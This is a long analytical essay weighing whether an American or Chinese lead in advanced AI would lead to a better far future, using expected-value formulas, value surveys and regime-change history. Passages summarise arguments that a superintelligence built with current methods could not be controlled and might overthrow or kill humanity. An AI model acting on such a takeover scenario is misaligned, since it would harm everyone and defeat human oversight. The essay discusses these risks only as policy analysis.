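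Digital minds could evolve much faster, because their owners could copy and modify them at will. Firms and states that ran the hardest-working copies would outgrow the rest, and traits that didn't help them compete would disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, even consciousness might disappear. In space, settlers who spent resources on anything except further settlement would fall behind. These pressures could lead to the same future whether America or China built advanced AI, just as the demands of swimming gave sharks and dolphins similar fins.

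Countries today seem able to survive many choices that hurt them, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate institutions that do badly at any one stage. If growth and invention slow down, competition could again determine which institutions survive.

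He sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Rivals could cooperate without one, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders did until ships could reach them. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, then:

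P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Someone who put these at 60%, 70% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. The numbers are only an illustration. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, and he leaves open whether such a future would be good or bad.

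The argument is weakest in the cases the analyst cares about most. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could become the world government and lock in its goals before competition changed them. If no country gains that much power, competition may well decide the outcome, but then a few months' lead probably wouldn't have shaped the far future. Competition could also change both sides before either wins. A country that spent decades adopting whatever made it stronger might end up more like its rival than it was at the start.

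### If nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the contest over who builds advanced AI because they think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue against the "good guys" trying to secure the lead. Current methods, they argue, don't produce AI that does what its makers intend, so good intentions don't help: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Learning to make AI do what its makers intend would normally take a lot of trial and error, but with superintelligence nobody would survive the first serious error. They say AI engineers are worse placed than the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manuals but had them, and whose reactor physicists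 understood. AI engineers have no such manuals or understanding.

Lawfare's review calls the book's central claim unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. If any of these turns out better than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, who builds the AI matters again. For instance, if alignment is very hard but possible, a more careful builder would have a better chance of achieving it.

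Even if they're right, the analyst's policy could do harm, because they also think humanity could still stop building such systems. Suppose the only way to survive is an international halt that lasts until people know how to control them, and that this has a 10% chance of happening. Then s is 0.1 whoever leads, and the first colleague's benefit falls from +0.0048 to +0.0006. If the push for an American lead makes the halt one percentage point less likely, the loss is 0.0085, about fourteen times that remaining benefit.

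### What a small gap does to the sign

If America would create the better future, convergence and competition can reduce or even eliminate its advantage, but they can't make China's future better than America's, because they only bring qA and qB closer together. The other terms in the analyst's formula don't shrink with that gap, so they matter more by comparison.

Suppose the American future is worth 1 and the Chinese future 0.7, but American laboratories take more risks, so sA is 0.7 and sB is 0.8. Multiplying each future's value by its s gives 0.70 for America and 0.56 for China, so America is clearly the better controller. If both countries would converge on a future worth 1, the products become 0.70 and 0.80, and China is better only because it is more careful.

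This reasoning assumes that convergence is equally likely under both controllers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it only under reasonably good conditions, which one controller might be more likely to provide. If a future with convergence is worth 0.9 and one without it 0.1, and the chance of convergence is 50% under A and 30% under B, then qA is 0.50 and qB is 0.34. Someone could therefore be quite optimistic about convergence and still care a great deal about who gains control.

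If the chances are equal, convergence lowers the break-even level of extra risk. With the first colleague's original numbers, and each country equally likely to lead after the push, that level was 0.56 percentage points. If he comes to think there's a 50% chance that both countries would converge on a future worth 1, it falls to 0.26 points. At 90%, it falls to about 0.05 points, so he would have to oppose any push that added more than about one chance in 2,000 of catastrophe.

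## Why do many think a democratic lead is better, and do the arguments hold?

Many people who work for an American lead think the gap between the two futures is wide. They expect a future under democratic control to be much better than one under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Their argument needs four premises:

1. A controller's political institutions shape how it uses AI.
2. Democracies notice and correct their mistakes, including moral ones, better than autocracies do.
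3. The United States and its allies are better than China in this respect.
4. The difference lasts until the decisive period, when lock-in becomes possible.

If all four are true, a future that avoids catastrophe would be worth more under America than under China, so qA is higher than qB. The premises leave open which country is more likely to avoid catastrophe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues mainly that democracies can correct their mistakes. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". A dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to lock in his rule, and nobody could correct his mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on Americans being wiser or kinder than Chinese people.

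Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) from the point that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He ranks the actors he worries about, with the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He wants to arm democracies with AI, but compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

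Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and leads by 12 to 24 months, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and the CCP uses their models for repression at home while Chinese firms sell cheap AI abroad. Anthropic assumes in the first scenario that a long lead produces good rules, so the scenarios are not evidence that it does.

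Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, so it stands to gain from the policies it recommends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making the case for a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the same case in an essay against AI safety regulation. These interests are a reason to check the argument's premises, though they don't make the argument wrong.

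### Do institutions shape how a country uses AI?

Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to watch people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage. Politics also affects the models themselves. When researchers audited the Chinese model DeepSeek, politically sensitive material often appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, mentions this finding but draws a parallel with American models, which won't explain how to cook methamphetamine and which present both sides when asked about genocide in Gaza. The parallel between the models is fair, but Americans can easily look up what a model leaves out about politics, while the Chinese state censors the other sources too.

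The same author thinks the US government's own use of AI is no more responsible than China's, and accuses the White House of using AI in illegal wars, trying to harm an American company that had safety concerns, and being open to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If these accusations are right, democratic institutions restrain a government less than supporters of a democratic lead assume, though they still give its opponents more ways to resist than authoritarian ones do.

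Amodei argues that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution. Such recordings used to be useless because nobody could sort through them, but AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from them. He wants new laws against this kind of surveillance, and possibly a constitutional amendment.

Such protections mainly help citizens. In the comments on the early-2026 post *China Derangement Syndrome*, a reader living outside the United States noted that Anthropic's red line was mass *domestic* surveillance. When he objected that he shouldn't be under surveillance either, several Americans told him to be more relaxed about it.

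The far future adds a difficulty, because constitutions mostly limit a government's methods, and nothing in the American one bears on how many digital minds to create or what lives to give them. Predicting how a government would use other galaxies from how it treats dissidents today is a guess, but a reasonable one, since a ruler who tolerates no dissent on small matters probably won't tolerate it on large ones.

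### Do democracies correct their mistakes?

In a democracy, many people can help correct a mistaken policy. Critics point out the mistake, newspapers spread the criticism, courts may block the policy, and voters can choose new leaders who have no need to defend it. An autocrat can change his mind too, but telling him he is wrong is dangerous.

Free speech matters especially for moral change, because new moral views usually start out unpopular. Elections help less. The United States had elected governments for more than seventy years before it abolished slavery, and abolition took a civil war. Enslaved people could not vote. An autocracy can sometimes reform faster. In 1950, within a year of founding the People's Republic, the CCP banned arranged marriage and concubinage. But when every reform needs the ruler's approval, society is unlikely to discover that the ruler's own values are wrong.

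Animals and digital minds are a hard test of the case for a democratic lead because they depend on others to speak for them. Democracies have a real advantage here, since free speech lets campaigners work openly against practices like factory farming. But that advantage has not done much for animals so far. Western countries still factory farm on an enormous scale, and most voters like cheap meat. If a company owned a billion digital workers, its shareholders could vote and pay lobbyists, but the workers couldn't.

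Openness also affects whether anyone learns from accidents. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter expects the world to hear less about warning signs and reckless decisions if China leads, and cites the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replies that top laboratories publish little wherever they are. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. An American engineer who sees something dangerous can go to the press. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* says a Chinese engineer would have to speak "up" and not "out", and hope that officials wanted to know. With Chernobyl in mind, it predicts that many officials would ignore the problem because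 nobody wants to be known as a troublemaker.

The same essay also gives a reason to trust the CCP more, taken from an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The CCP fears anything that might threaten its hold on power, and a superintelligence outside human control would be a greater threat than any it has faced. It may therefore be more willing than Washington to stop a dangerous project. The essay notes that the Chinese government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, and has refused Nvidia's H200 chips even though the US lifted its ban on selling them. Refusing the chips may only show that China wants to build up its own industry, but China doesn't seem to be putting the AI race above everything else. If the argument is right, we should raise our estimate of sB, China's chance of avoiding catastrophe, but a Chinese future could still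 be worth less than an American one.

Democracies also need time to correct their course. A commenter in the 2025 thread expects America to have a couple of chances to change direction radically before the long-term future is locked in, while China might have none. But if AI goes from roughly human level to a decisive advantage within eighteen months, America may not hold a presidential election in between.

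China made at least one enormous correction when it gave up most of Mao's economic policies, but it could do so only after he died. Autocracies have often changed course only when the ruler died, and his death would no longer help if he had copied his mind. This seems to be the best reason to think autocracy would be worse with advanced AI than it has been without it. Democracies could also get worse once their leaders no longer need citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

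### The Chinese government's own case

The CCP says its system is democratic. In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, the Chinese government calls it a "whole-process people's democracy" and argues that people don't have true democracy if they take part only by voting in elections. It says a government should consult people continually, for instance when it drafts laws and plans local services, and people should judge it by whether it solves their problems. On this account, competing parties serve particular interests, while the CCP serves the whole people and can carry out plans over decades; its current plans run to the middle of the century. Its defenders point to China's rapid growth and to the end of absolute poverty, which the government declared in 2021.

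In *Against Political Equality* (2019), the philosopher Bai Tongdong of Fudan University in Shanghai objects that one person, one vote gives no effective voice to people who can't vote, including foreigners and future generations. If most people who will ever live are not yet born, this is a serious fault in democracy. Bai would keep an elected chamber but add a second one whose members are chosen on merit. But he is defending an ideal, and today's China falls well short of it.

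Long-term planning is an advantage only if the plan is good or someone can stop it. During the Great Leap Forward, officials greatly exaggerated harvests, the state took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The Chinese government also kept its one-child policy for about two decades after the birth rate had fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. Elected politicians often neglect the future, as Bai says, but their neglect usually leaves later generations free to do better. A government that used advanced AI to carry out a thousand-year plan might not leave them that freedom.

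The white paper's test has a similar weakness. We can judge a government by whether it solves people's problems only if someone independent can say when it hasn't.

### How different are the two countries?

Much of Aschenbrenner's case against the CCP is a list of what it has done and says it will do. It put a million Uyghurs in camps and crushed a free Hong Kong, it tracks phones and censors messages, and it says it will take Taiwan. He admits that he doesn't know its intentions and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence.

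Some of these abuses would matter less over the very long run than they do today. The minorities that China now persecutes would be a tiny share of a population of trillions. Central planning, another common complaint, might hold back the economy less if superintelligent planners avoided the worst blunders. A government that nobody could overthrow would also have less reason to police what people say. But secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, and freedom to criticise a government is worth less if nothing can change that government. The abuses also still matter as evidence of how the CCP treats people who are in its way. A government willing to lock up a million people might be just as ruthless with digital minds.

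The comparison with Taiwan suggests that the trouble comes from institutions more than from Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's language and tradition and spent almost four decades under martial law. It now has competitive elections and a free press, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Taiwan is only one case, and it has long depended on American support. But if institutions matter more, the argument supports a lead by whichever country has the better ones at the decisive time, and that might not be America. Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. If America's fail before lock-in becomes possible, an American lead could give an autocrat control of the most powerful technology.

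Comparing the United States and China by numbers doesn't settle the matter. One commenter on *China Derangement Syndrome* proposed judging countries by how many people they imprison and how many they kill in foreign wars, and thought the United States did worse on both. Others replied that his figures left out China's censorship of films and websites and its household registration system, which restricts migration from the countryside to the cities. He later agreed that imprisonment was a weaker signal than he had thought, but still considered foreign wars a strong one.

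People also disagree about which country would share the wealth from AI more widely. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant trusts China more, because the gains from American growth have gone mostly to the very rich for about fifty years. Another replies that Xi Jinping campaigns for "common prosperity" but opposes what he calls welfarism, and would rather spend on strategic industries than help consumers. This second participant also thinks mass unemployment could push American voters towards a universal basic income, whatever politicians kept calling the system. The 2026 essay predicts an American oligarchy instead. In the far future this difference might be small, because keeping everyone comfortable would cost either government very little.

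### Would China impose its system on others?

*China Derangement Syndrome* argues that American warnings mix up several different fears: that China might overthrow the US government, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or that it might simply become strong enough that America could never overthrow the CCP.

The author thinks the fear of Chinese conquest is unfounded. China has one military base abroad, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has settled most of its land border disputes by compromise. Unlike Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, it has little history of going to war overseas to spread an ideology.

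The comments under the post weaken this case. The author claimed that China had never attacked a country it didn't border, but a commenter pointed out that a Chinese fleet once invaded Sri Lanka. Others noted that a country can conquer the world by attacking its neighbours first, and that since 1949 China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. The post also left out Taiwan. The most important objection is that China may have been peaceful abroad only because its navy was weak. The author concedes that this could be right, since a European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as harmless for similar reasons.

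China's past restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage. America's record is slightly better evidence. America was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs for most of that time and its people were tired of war.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies just after the United States had invaded another country. It also finds his argument strange because he concedes that the likeliest victims of Chinese AI are the Chinese people themselves. Repression at home doesn't show that a country threatens anyone else. Amodei's essay contains an answer to this, which is that even if no country conquers another, the world might split into autocratic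 blocs whose populations could never free themselves. To anyone who cares about everyone's far future, that would be terrible even if China never invaded America.

But then an American lead would have to change China, and its proponents disagree about whether it should. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of them. Aschenbrenner would promise China "noninterference in their affairs" in exchange for accepting limits on superintelligence. Amodei, in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes more of Amodei's plan, which is to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the democracies' strategy to promote democracy. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, the CCP could still lock in its rule over China, so the American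 lead would matter mainly for everyone else and for who settles space.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the strategy whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and thinks it is bad for America's own security. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he worries that nobody knows how to control such systems. This objection is compatible with all four premises, since pushing for a lead could be a mistake even if America were a much better controller.

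### How the answer depends on ethics

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much better the future would be if America led rather than China, or even whether it would be better. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe and ends up with one of three futures. In the free future, people flourish and can question anything. In the comfortable future, they are healthy and content but have no say in how they live. In the cruel future, huge numbers of beings suffer extremely. As invented numbers, let the chances of the free, comfortable and cruel futures be 50%, 48% and 2% if America leads, and 20%, 79% and 1% if China leads. The free future is always worth 1.

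| What matters | Value of the comfortable future | Value of the cruel future | qA (America) | qB (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare alone | 0.8 | −1 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Liberty for its own sake too | 0.3 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Preventing extreme suffering first | 0.8 | −20 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Someone who cares only about welfare sees little difference here, because contented people without freedom are nearly as well off as free people. Suppose the analyst's policy raises America's chance of control by two percentage points, to 50%, and both countries have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the analyst cares only about welfare, she should oppose the policy when it adds more than about 0.08 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If she also values liberty for its own sake, she could accept up to about 0.6 points.

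Someone who cares only about welfare, and values liberty only because it helps people find out what is good, can still find a large gap. If the best lives are far better than merely comfortable ones, and people need freedom to discover them, the comfortable future might be worth only 0.05. Then qA is 0.50 and qB is 0.23, a wider gap than for someone who values liberty for its own sake.

The sign reverses in the last row of the table. With these chances, China becomes the better controller once the cruel future is more than about five times as bad as the free one is good. This assumes that a cruel future is twice as likely under America. One reason to think so is that private groups in a free society might be able to use enormous computing power to create suffering minds without anyone stopping them. Another is that groups with different values could threaten one another. A dictatorship would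 contain fewer such groups, but if the dictator were cruel, nobody could stop him.

If we swap the two chances, so that the cruel future has a 1% chance under America and 2% under China, and adjust the comfortable future's chances to match, qA rises to 0.69 and qB falls to 0.42. A difference of one percentage point in either direction decides which country is better, and we can't estimate the chance of a cruel future nearly that precisely from present evidence about the two governments.

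## Do people in different countries hold different values about the long-run future?

Ordinary people's values, as well as their governments, could affect how America or China uses its most capable AI systems. Voters choose leaders, laboratories hire many of their staff locally and train models to please customers, and a government might one day ask its AI to do what citizens want. If one public were much crueller or more generous than the other, that would be a reason to expect qA and qB to differ.

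Only some values matter much for the long-run future. People who care about foreigners and future generations are less likely to use all their resources for themselves. Concern for animals might extend to digital minds, which could outnumber everyone else. Tolerance of dissent and openness to moral change affect whether anyone can correct a mistake. A desire for retribution is the most worrying, because it could make extreme suffering a goal of policy rather than an accident. Differences in all these values would matter less if people's moral views tended to converge.

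### What cross-national surveys find

The Global Preferences Survey is among the best sources on how generous and patient people are. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports its results for 80,000 people in 76 countries. Gallup interviewed them in 2012, mostly in nationally representative samples. According to Our World in Data, Falk and colleagues chose wording that, in earlier experiments, predicted what people did when real rewards were at stake. Americans score higher on patience and Chinese people score somewhat higher on altruism, and both countries are above the world average on both measures.

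Patience here means giving up something today to benefit more later. A person who saves for her own retirement is patient, but she may not care about anyone born after her death.

Charitable giving seems to contradict the altruism scores. In a 2016 comparison of 24 countries by the Charities Aid Foundation, Americans gave 1.44% of GDP and Chinese people 0.03%, which put China at the bottom. But giving depends on income, tax rules, churches and how freely the state lets charities operate, as well as on generosity. Most American donations also stay in America, so they are weak evidence of how much Americans care about foreigners.

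In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, more than six in ten Chinese respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than four in ten Americans. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) found that people in China and other Confucian countries tend to have a narrower circle in mind when they answer this question. High reported trust may therefore reflect trust in neighbours and colleagues more than goodwill towards strangers.

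Careful translation can't remove this problem. *Preferences* (Falk 2017) describes how the Global Preferences Survey team tried to keep the meaning of its questions the same across languages. One translator turned the German original into English, French or Spanish, a second translated that version into the local language, and a third translated it back. If the meaning had changed, they repeated the process until all three agreed. This process can catch mistranslations, but a correctly translated phrase may still bring different people to mind in different countries.

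Surveys about climate change offer an indirect measure of concern for future generations. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. About four in five people in China said they would, compared with almost half in the United States. But people also want to protect themselves and their children from climate change, and those who said yes did not have to give any money.

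The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from an online game. Players chose whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. Players in many countries preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but players in East Asia had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. That weaker preference may reflect respect for the elderly rather than indifference to the future. The players were also disproportionately young men who had found the game online.

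The Chinese and American publics differ widely on AI itself. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported an Ipsos poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. These answers also reflect how much risk a public would accept more than what it would do with a safe superintelligence.

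The findings are mixed, and none of them measures how people would treat digital minds. They don't show that people in one country have better values for the far future than people in another.

### A survey about creating hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* asks how many people would approve of making their enemies suffer forever, a question much closer to the worst futures. It warns that fanatics with advanced AI could do this with little effort. Its survey covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

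One statement was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were that the world should have a system for making deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create one if they could. Because it's easy to agree with such statements without thinking, the survey counted only people who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

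By this measure, 11–14% of people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan wanted to create hell, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across all three statements, the figures were about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States.

If the survey is right, a country with fewer believers in hell doesn't necessarily have fewer people who want to create one. That would weaken a plausible argument that someone who cares above all about preventing extreme suffering might prefer a Chinese lead, because belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West than in mostly atheist or agnostic China. It would also be a reason to doubt the assumption in the analyst's table that the cruel future is twice as likely under America.

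However, the results exclude about two-thirds of the sample, leaving 1,084 people. The excluded respondents failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible ages, or gave percentages that added up to more than 110% when asked what share of humanity deserved an extremely happy life and what share deserved eternal pain. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents remained.

Among Chinese respondents who passed the attention checks, a quarter thought that at least 10% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, which is alarming. The corresponding figure was 58% in a supplementary table that covered 2,980 people, including many who had not been paying attention. The difference shows how much careless answers can distort a result.

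The main measure is more robust. Someone clicking at random would agree with the hell statement about three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in eleven, so only about 4% of random clickers would give both answers. Adding the discarded respondents back changed the results little. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but slightly less retributive results.

But the comparison between countries depends heavily on which answers one counts. In the two Western countries, 18–20% agreed with the hell statement, compared with 51–57% in the other four. In Pakistan, 51% agreed, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Pakistan therefore looks far more vengeful than the United States if one counts everyone who agreed with the statement, but about the same if one counts only those who gave all three answers.

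Respondents also came from different recruitment websites, Prolific for the US and UK samples and Positly for the other four. Among Americans on Prolific, 39% called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly. The Positly figure was much closer to those from representative surveys. Some of the gap between America and China may therefore reflect differences between the websites' users.

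Chance could also explain the gap. If the 1,084 people had been spread evenly, with about 180 per country, a difference between 12% and 17.5% would have a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. Asking the same people three similar questions doesn't solve this.

Many respondents may not have meant what they said. The authors suspect that people rushing through the survey to earn money thought the question was whether they were for or against evil people. But the authors add that with a powerful enough AI, carrying out a wish might take no more thought than answering a survey. The results are some evidence that a worrying minority exists in every country surveyed, but much weaker evidence that this minority is larger in China than in America.

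### Do people in China answer frankly?

Fear can also distort people's answers to survey questions about politics. China Leadership Monitor notes that scholars have continued to run political surveys in China even as Xi Jinping's government has tightened control over research. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of Chinese respondents expressed a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government, but some may have been afraid to say otherwise.

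Researchers can use a list experiment to test whether people hide their views when asked directly. In a 2018 survey of 1,602 Chinese internet users, one group saw a list of neighbours, classmates or colleagues, drug users and the police, and said how many they trusted, without saying which. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. Because the lists were assigned at random, any difference between the averages should come from the added item. The second group's average was 0.767 higher, which implies that 76.7% trusted the central government. When the researchers asked directly, 90.4% said they did.

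Two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people, found larger gaps:

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

Even the lower figures may be too high, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

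Estimates of the gap vary a lot. A nationally representative survey in 2012–13 found a gap of only four percentage points, but it used face-to-face interviews, in which an interviewer may see a respondent counting items on their fingers. Robinson and Tannenberg found a gap of 16–22 points in an online survey (*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, 2018). They warn that the gap can bias comparisons between democracies and autocracies, because people in democracies have less reason to hide their views.

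*In Search of Self-Censorship (2020)* offers some evidence that fear is less widespread. It compares how often people skip questions about their regime with how often they skip less sensitive political questions. In many autocracies the difference is no larger than in democracies. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents didn't give more politically correct answers after hearing that the Communist Party was connected to the survey. But comparing skipped questions doesn't detect people who answer and lie. People also lie for reasons other than fear. In the 2018 survey, people who were especially keen to make a good impression exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did.

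These experiments mostly concern support for the government, so they don't show that Chinese people also lie about charity or punishment. An experiment in Beijing found that people were more honest about economic issues than about fundamental political ones. Direct questions about tolerance of dissent are probably the least reliable, but tolerance of dissent is one of the values the analyst most needs to compare.

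### From the public to the controller

Even a perfect survey of the public might reveal little about the people in charge. In March 2018, China removed the limit on how many terms its president could serve. In the survey that began the next month, 59.6% of those who took a side supported the change when asked directly. The list experiment put support at about 37%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small majority. The leadership didn't need to know whether most people agreed before making a decision that could shape Chinese politics for decades.

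Leaders also differ from the public because of how they reach power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that many leaders of fanatical movements were malignant narcissists, while their followers were often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. If 12% of Americans and 17.5% of Chinese people really would punish others forever, picking each country's ruler at random would give those same chances of getting such a person. But China's chance would fall below 7% if its system promoted such people only a third as often as everyone else, and rise to 39% if it promoted them three times as often. How a country selects its leaders could easily matter more than the difference between the two publics.

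The people who build AI may not share the public's views either, so an American laboratory's views about risk may differ from those of the American public. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared survey responses from 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters. The voters thought harm from AI was more likely and would be worse, and more of them wanted to slow development. The two groups mostly agreed on who should manage the risks, and more than half of each preferred international bodies. Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 invited researchers took part, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

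Falk and colleagues also found that the preferences they measured varied more within countries than between them. Suppose two countries have the same spread of altruism, but their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. A random person from the more altruistic country would be more altruistic than a random person from the other only 58% of the time. An analyst could therefore infer very little about a future controller's altruism from their nationality.

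However, small differences in averages can matter more at the extremes. If altruism follows a bell curve in both countries, the share of people at least three standard deviations above the less altruistic country's average would be about two and a half times as large in the more altruistic country. This could matter if power tends to go to unusual people. But most surveys are too small to measure such rare people directly, and a bell curve may not describe them well.

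National averages would matter most if a controller followed them, for instance by asking every citizen what the AI should do. This seems more likely in a democracy, where leaders need votes, so a survey of Americans is probably a better guide to an American controller than a survey of Chinese people is to a Chinese one.

Public opinion also changes. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. The Global Preferences Survey uses interviews from 2012, so its results might already be out of date for some countries.

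Some of these changes may come from the government. In the 2020 list experiments, Chinese people with a college education were 10–20 percentage points more supportive of the regime on several questions than those who had left school after middle school. The gap might exist because the state has reshaped what students learn, or because graduates have done well under its economic policies. If teaching explains the gap, the public gets some of its values from the government. A government with advanced AI could shape the public's values much more effectively, and their present values would then be a poor guide to what the country would want later.

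## How often do great powers change their regimes and values?

The case for a democratic lead requires the difference between the American and Chinese governments to last until lock-in becomes possible. If America might be an autocracy by then, or China a democracy, comparing their current governments isn't enough. The history of great powers gives a rough idea of how likely such changes are.

### Counting changes since 1900

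This count covers eight countries that have been great powers for at least part of the time since 1900: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and China. They add up to 1,000 country-years from 1900 to 2025. The count leaves out Austria-Hungary, which broke up in 1918, so it slightly understates how often great powers change.

A country counts here as a democracy if elected politicians control the government, even if only some adults can vote. An occupation and the government that followed it count as one change. The dates are the usual historical ones, and some are approximate.

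| Country | Moves between democracy and autocracy | Moves from one autocracy to another |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | none |
| Britain | none | none |
| France | 1940, 1944 | none |
| Germany | 1918, 1933, 1949 | none |
| Italy | 1922, 1946 | none |
| Japan | 1952 | 1932 |
| Russia | 1991, early 2000s | 1917 (twice) |
| China | none | 1912, 1928, 1949 |

The middle column lists ten changes, a rate of 1% per country per year. Adding the last column brings the total to sixteen, or 1.6% per country per year. Someone who doubts that Russia was ever a democracy would remove two changes from the middle column.

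In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define an autocratic regime by the formal or informal rules that decide which group leaders come from and who can constrain them. By this definition, a country can change regimes without becoming a democracy. Iran has been an autocracy since 1925, but the shahs and the clerics who overthrew them ran different regimes. China has never become a democracy either, but the fall of its last emperor and the Communist victory in 1949 each put a completely different group in charge.

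Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Counting only moves to democracy makes these regimes seem to last twice as long as they do, while counting every change of leader makes them seem about half as stable as they are. The pattern is the same for the eight great powers, whose autocratic regimes lasted about 59 years on average if only moves to democracy count, and about 29 years if every breakdown does.

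The count also depends on whether a democracy must let all adults vote. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly report of the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), that most people date real American democracy from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act banned racial discrimination in voting. Under that requirement, the United States gains a change in 1965 and Britain gains one in 1928, when women got the vote on the same terms as men. France and Italy each lose one, because women there couldn't vote before the Second World War. The total happens to stay at ten, but the number of democracies that failed falls from four to two.

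Six of the ten moves in the middle column followed defeat or liberation in a world war. The other four are Mussolini's rise, Hitler's rise, the Soviet collapse and Russia's return to autocracy. Nobody is likely to occupy the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, so their rate may be closer to 0.4% a year.

### Changes within a generation

In 1930 Germany was a republic with competitive elections. Three years later Hitler took power, and by 1945 his government had started a world war and murdered six million Jews. By 1955 West Germany was a parliamentary democracy and a member of NATO. Someone predicting Germany's long-run influence from its government would have reached very different conclusions in 1930, 1940 and 1955.

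German institutions changed faster than German opinion. In surveys during the American occupation, about half of respondents still thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. If someone had locked in the West German public's values then, the new constitution would have been a poor guide to the result.

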